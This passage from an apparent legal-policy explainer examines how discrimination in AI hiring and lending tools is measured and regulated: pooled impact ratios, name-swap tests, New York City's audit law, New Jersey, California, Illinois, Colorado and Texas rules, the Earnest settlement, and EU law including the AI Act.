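| Employer X | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Employer Y | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 460 (46%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

Each employer has an impact ratio of 1.00, but the pooled ratio is 0.30, only because more of group B applied to the selective employer. An expert can avoid this error by comparing applicants within each job opening. For each opening, the expert calculates how many group B applicants would be selected if both groups had the same chance, and subtracts that from the actual number. The expert then adds up the differences across openings. In this example, the expected numbers are 50 and 90, the same as the actual numbers, so the total difference is zero.

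Even if the combined results across thousands of openings showed a large shortfall, Workday could argue that the tool wasn't switched on for some of them. The plaintiffs could answer by comparing openings where employers used the tool with similar openings where they didn't. They would need configuration records as well as hiring decisions.

### The magnet-school case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to magnet schools, public schools that draw pupils from a wide area and are often selective. The case concerns what comparison a plaintiff needs to show intentional discrimination. Even when a plaintiff alleges a discriminatory purpose, courts usually ask whether a neutral rule put a group at a disadvantage, and the answer can depend on what the group's results are compared with.

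In 2020, the school board for a selective high school in Virginia dropped the school's entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. The share of offers that went to Asian American applicants fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court found no disadvantage, because Asian Americans made up only about 49% of applicants and so still had an above-average success rate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito dissented, objecting that this reasoning lets officials discriminate against any group as long as that group remains more successful than others.

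The appeals court compared each group's share of offers with its share of applicants, which is similar to the comparison in an impact ratio. The parents who sued wanted to compare results before and after the change. The choice of comparison matters to an employer searching for a less discriminatory alternative. When the employer in the earlier example replaced Prompt 1 with Prompt 2, the number of group A applicants selected fell from 86 to 82 out of 200. Group A's selection rate was still higher than group B's, at 41% compared with 34%. A comparison between the groups would therefore show no disadvantage to group A, while a before-and-after comparison would show that it had lost four places.

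That loss alone wouldn't prove intent, but the employer's records of the search might be evidence of why it changed the prompt. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The magnet-school ruling will directly concern public bodies, but employers will read it closely because courts often use similar reasoning in Title VII cases.

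### Name-swap evidence when the question is intent

Name-swap tests become more relevant as the focus shifts from impact to intent. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that courts should test whether a trait caused a decision by changing "one thing at a time" to "see if the outcome changes". A name-swap test follows the same logic, but it changes a signal of race or sex rather than the trait itself.

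The best name-swap audit would use the plaintiff's own application and the employer's tool. Suppose an expert runs the application under 100 Black names, including the plaintiff's, and 100 white names, and it passes 62 times under the Black names and 81 times under the white names. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* ≈ 3.0). The expert would need the exact model, prompt and settings that the employer used at the time, so an employer that replaced them without keeping a copy may have destroyed the most informative evidence in the case.

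When swapping names changes a tool's decision, the result shows what caused the decision but not what the employer intended. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about public jobs, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effects on a group, not merely in spite of them. An employer that knew nothing about a name effect has a plausible defence. One that saw the test results and kept using the tool has a much weaker one, although a plaintiff might still struggle to prove that the employer wanted the effect.

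This gives employers a reason not to test, or to have lawyers run the tests so the results stay privileged. Disparate impact law creates a better incentive, because an employer can be liable for an unjustified disparity whether or not it tested for one.

The plaintiffs may also be white or male applicants. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names over white ones, and most favoured women over men. After *Ames*, white and male applicants need no more evidence than anyone else to prove disparate treatment, and the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same is true of disparate impact. If an employer's tool behaves like those models, a name-swap test could be such an applicant's strongest evidence, even if the tool's selection rates show no disadvantage to white or male applicants as a group.

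## Tests required by states, cities and the European Union

Federal law lets people sue over a disparity but doesn't require employers to look for one. New York City requires an annual test. New Jersey, California and Illinois make employers liable for discriminatory results but let them choose their own tests. The European Union will require companies that develop hiring tools to check their data for bias, but it has delayed the requirement.

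### New York City's annual audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit compares impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability, which were two of the three traits in Derek Mobley's original claims against Workday.

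The auditor must normally use data from actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official Q&A, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that they need not have hired for the same kind of job. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data to a pooled audit, but the rules set no minimum share. The pooled ratio can therefore differ greatly from the ratio at any one employer, as in the earlier example, where two employers each had a ratio of 1.00 but their pooled ratio was 0.30.

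Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results, and can then keep using the tool whatever the results are. In one of the sample audits in the city's rules, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result would comply with the law by publishing it, but could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. An employer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

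The city's guidance bars the use of inferred race or sex in any bias audit, which rules out BISG. An employer without demographic data must use other employers' data or test data. HackerRank (2024) nevertheless published an audit of its plagiarism detector that relied on inferred labels. The auditor noted that these labels probably made the dataset "test data" under the rules, but that is hard to reconcile with the city's ban on inferred data.

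### Employers decide whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a language model's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight needs no audit, but would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

The output must also be "simplified", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The rules exclude software that only transcribes or translates. They don't mention résumé summaries. A summary that assesses the candidate's fit might count as a recommendation, but a purely factual one probably would not.

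This discretion makes compliance hard to measure. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They point out that an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The penalties for one tool would come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

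### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but none of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

Wright and colleagues' results look much more favourable, because 96% of the ratios in their smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of sex and race. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Many of the groups are small, so some of the low ratios are probably due to chance.

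Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

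*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

In another of the city's sample audits, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate divided by the white rate could range from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 250 the tool selected.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios they examined could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by inferring applicants' groups from names and addresses, but the city bans the use of inferred data.

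About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and some of these audits barely tested the tool. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. More than half of the audits (54%) reported an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the highest rate is always the denominator.

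The city has done little to correct these problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Enforcement depends on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city received only two complaints in that period, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The city has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

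Better enforcement would not change what the audit measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries, and 15 of 20 sectors had salary gaps. The paper argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have missed these disparities. This is probably right about the salary gaps. An audit of a shortlisting tool would examine the shortlisting stage, though it wouldn't have to separate jobs by salary.

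### New Jersey's standard for alternatives

New Jersey's disparate impact rules took effect on December 15, 2025, and cover employment, housing, lending, public accommodations and contracting. An employer is responsible for a tool's results even if a vendor developed it (Boudjalis, 2026, *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*). The state doesn't require anyone to run a test, but this responsibility gives employers good reason to test a tool before someone sues.

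New Jersey's rules are most distinctive in their treatment of less discriminatory alternatives. The original proposal required an alternative to be "equally effective", the standard that the U.S. Justice Department now wants for federal employment cases. The state removed the phrase after civil rights lawyers objected. In *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights explains that an alternative must still serve the organisation's legitimate interest, but can be somewhat slower or more expensive than the original practice.

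In the earlier example of an employer comparing prompts, Prompt 2 had a smaller disparity than the current prompt and almost the same validity. It would probably qualify as an alternative in New Jersey but probably fail the Justice Department's standard. Prompt 3 was much less valid, so it would be less likely to qualify, even in New Jersey.

Business groups objected that the change would weaken employers' defences and push them to consider race. The Division replied that removing the phrase "only minimally" changes the analysis. But elsewhere in the document, it argues that keeping the phrase would have made violations "substantially more difficult" to establish. The second statement is more convincing, because the two standards can lead to different outcomes whenever an alternative is slightly worse.

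Who must prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists depends on the type of case. In employment, the person complaining must identify one, as under federal law. In housing and housing finance, the landlord or lender must prove that none exists. Landlords and lenders objected that this forces them to prove a negative. The Division answered that they can assess the options better than tenants or borrowers can. The housing rule comes close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues proposed, because a lender that has never looked for an alternative will struggle to show that there isn't one.

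The New Jersey rules also incorporate the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference, so the EEOC's plan to rescind the Guidelines could create uncertainty in New Jersey too.

### California and Illinois

California's employment rules on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They prohibit disparate treatment and disparate impact but don't require any particular test. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) advises employers that a bias audit can still help them. Under the rules, a court can consider "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing", including how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded.

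This gives employers an incentive to test, which Local Law 144 does not, but an employer that finds a disparity and does nothing has produced evidence against itself. Workday was able to keep its test results secret, but an employer that uses its tests as a defence would probably have to disclose them, since courts generally don't let a party rely on evidence while withholding it as privileged.

A name-swap test would count as anti-bias testing in California, but a plaintiff could fairly object that it was too narrow if it were the employer's only test. Employers must keep records from automated decision systems for four years, so it should be possible to calculate selection rates even if the EEOC ends its own record-keeping requirement. Under California's general rules on business necessity, the standard is whether an alternative would serve the purpose "equally well", which is less favourable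 to plaintiffs than New Jersey's standard.

An Illinois law that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also requires them to notify workers and applicants when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law does not specify a test, measure or threshold. Individuals can bring claims themselves, and penalties can reach $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders.

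The Illinois law also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group in employment decisions. BISG similarly uses addresses to estimate race. The ban is aimed at employment decisions rather than audits of them, but the law contains no explicit exception for testing.

### Colorado's retreat and the Texas intent standard

Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024. It would have required companies using high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to do impact assessments. The state delayed the law's start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*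 (2026).

The law that replaced Colorado's AI Act drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

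These rights are a poor substitute for testing. An applicant whose employment gap lowered her score has no inaccurate information to correct, and she can't see that the same penalty affects one group more than others. Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply, but the new law won't produce the data needed to use them.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or using an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Under the law, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The state's older employment statute has its own disparate impact provision, so National Law Review goes too far in concluding that an employer whose tool produces discriminatory outcomes could face no liability under Texas law without proof of intent. Federal law also still applies.

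The Texas AI law concerns intent, and as in other intent cases, a name-swap test is more relevant than a comparison of selection rates but doesn't prove intent by itself. The law also gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing, which weakens the usual reason for avoiding tests.

### The Earnest settlement in Massachusetts

The CFPB's withdrawal from disparate impact doesn't affect state lending law (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and Massachusetts had already acted on its own. In July 2025, its attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, but the case settled without a court ruling on the allegations.

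Earnest's model for assessing applications to refinance student loans used the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. The state alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. It also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

A name-swap test would have missed the problem with the default rate, because changing an applicant's name doesn't change their college. Comparing approval rates could have revealed it, although Earnest would probably have had to estimate applicants' race. Earnest could have rescored the same applications without the default rate to find out how much it contributed. If the model predicted repayment about as well without it, that version would have been a less discriminatory alternative.

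The settlement required Earnest to set up fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its AI models, and to report regularly to the attorney general. It binds only Earnest, but it shows other lenders in the state that failing to test can become part of a case against them.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives, this occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put members of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage". To justify the practice, the organisation must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". A practice is hard to defend as necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so alternatives matter in Europe too.

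The directives allow national courts to consider statistics but don't require them to, and they contain no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this difference did not appear large enough on its face, but that a smaller disparity could suffice if it persisted for a long time. Britain's highest court later found the disparity large enough because it had persisted, but held that the rule was justified.

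Rejected applicants in the EU have the same trouble getting data as the plaintiffs in the Workday case. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a national court could treat the employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. If the facts together suggest it, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

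### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies AI systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people customers will use the system on.

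The Act doesn't specify an impact ratio or any other measure, and providers of hiring tools can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the EU's institutions reached a political agreement to delay them, until December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Until the duties apply, the equality directives remain the main EU protection against a biased hiring tool.

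Under the Act, a vendor that builds a hiring tool by writing a prompt for someone else's language model must examine its test data for bias. Whether the Act's other data duties apply is unclear. The Act limits these duties to test data for systems developed without training a model, and this vendor has trained nothing, but its tool contains a model that someone else trained.

European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems when they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Providers can usually test for disparities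 by sex or age without the exception, because neither is one of these sensitive categories.

The exception doesn't mention inferring ethnicity from names. The Court of Justice has held that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive data, so using a BISG-style estimate would probably need the same justification as using a person's own answer. The exception also covers only providers, which limits its use because employers hold most of the applicant data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to organisations that use AI systems.

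### What the model's developer can and can't supply

An employer that screens applicants with a general-purpose language model can get some useful evidence from the model's developer. The developer can run name-swap tests on each version of the model, report the results with the smallest difference each test could detect, and warn customers about known problems, such as penalties for dialect. It can also keep old versions available, so that an expert can later rerun the one used to screen a rejected applicant. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, but it doesn't require name-swap results.

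The developer can't calculate an employer's impact ratio because the calculation requires the employer's prompt, cutoff and final decisions, as well as data on its applicants and their group membership. Only the employer can compare scores with its workers' later performance, or decide how much validity it would give up for a smaller disparity. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses invented profiles with different names, therefore describes itself as "a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit".

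A vendor that sells a finished hiring tool writes the prompt and may hold data from many employers, so it can arrange much of a New York audit. The city still holds each employer responsible for making sure the audit takes place. In the EU, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then take on the data and bias duties, even though it has never seen the model's training data.

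### Comparing the requirements

In the table, "silent" means that the text doesn't address the method. Evidence from that method may still be admissible.

| Law | Outcome rates | Name-swap tests | Inferred group membership | Search for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Required every year, with no pass mark | Silent, but invented data are allowed when real data are insufficient | Barred from audits | Silent |
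| New Jersey | No routine test, but a disparity can support a claim | Silent | Silent | No search required, but landlords and housing lenders must prove that no alternative exists |
| California | No routine test, but a disparity can support a claim | Not named, but relevant as anti-bias testing | Silent | No search required, but an alternative that works "equally well" can defeat a defence |
| Illinois (AI law) | Bans discriminatory effects without naming a measure | Silent | Silent on testing, but bans ZIP codes as a proxy in decisions | Silent |
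| Colorado (from 2027) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Texas (AI law) | Not enough alone to show intent | Silent, but the company's own testing can support a defence | Silent | Silent |
| EU equality directives | National courts may consider them | Silent | Silent | No search required, but the practice must be "necessary" |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties) | Requires checks for bias without naming a measure | Silent | Silent on inference, but allows sensitive data under strict conditions | Requires steps to reduce bias, but silent on comparing alternatives |
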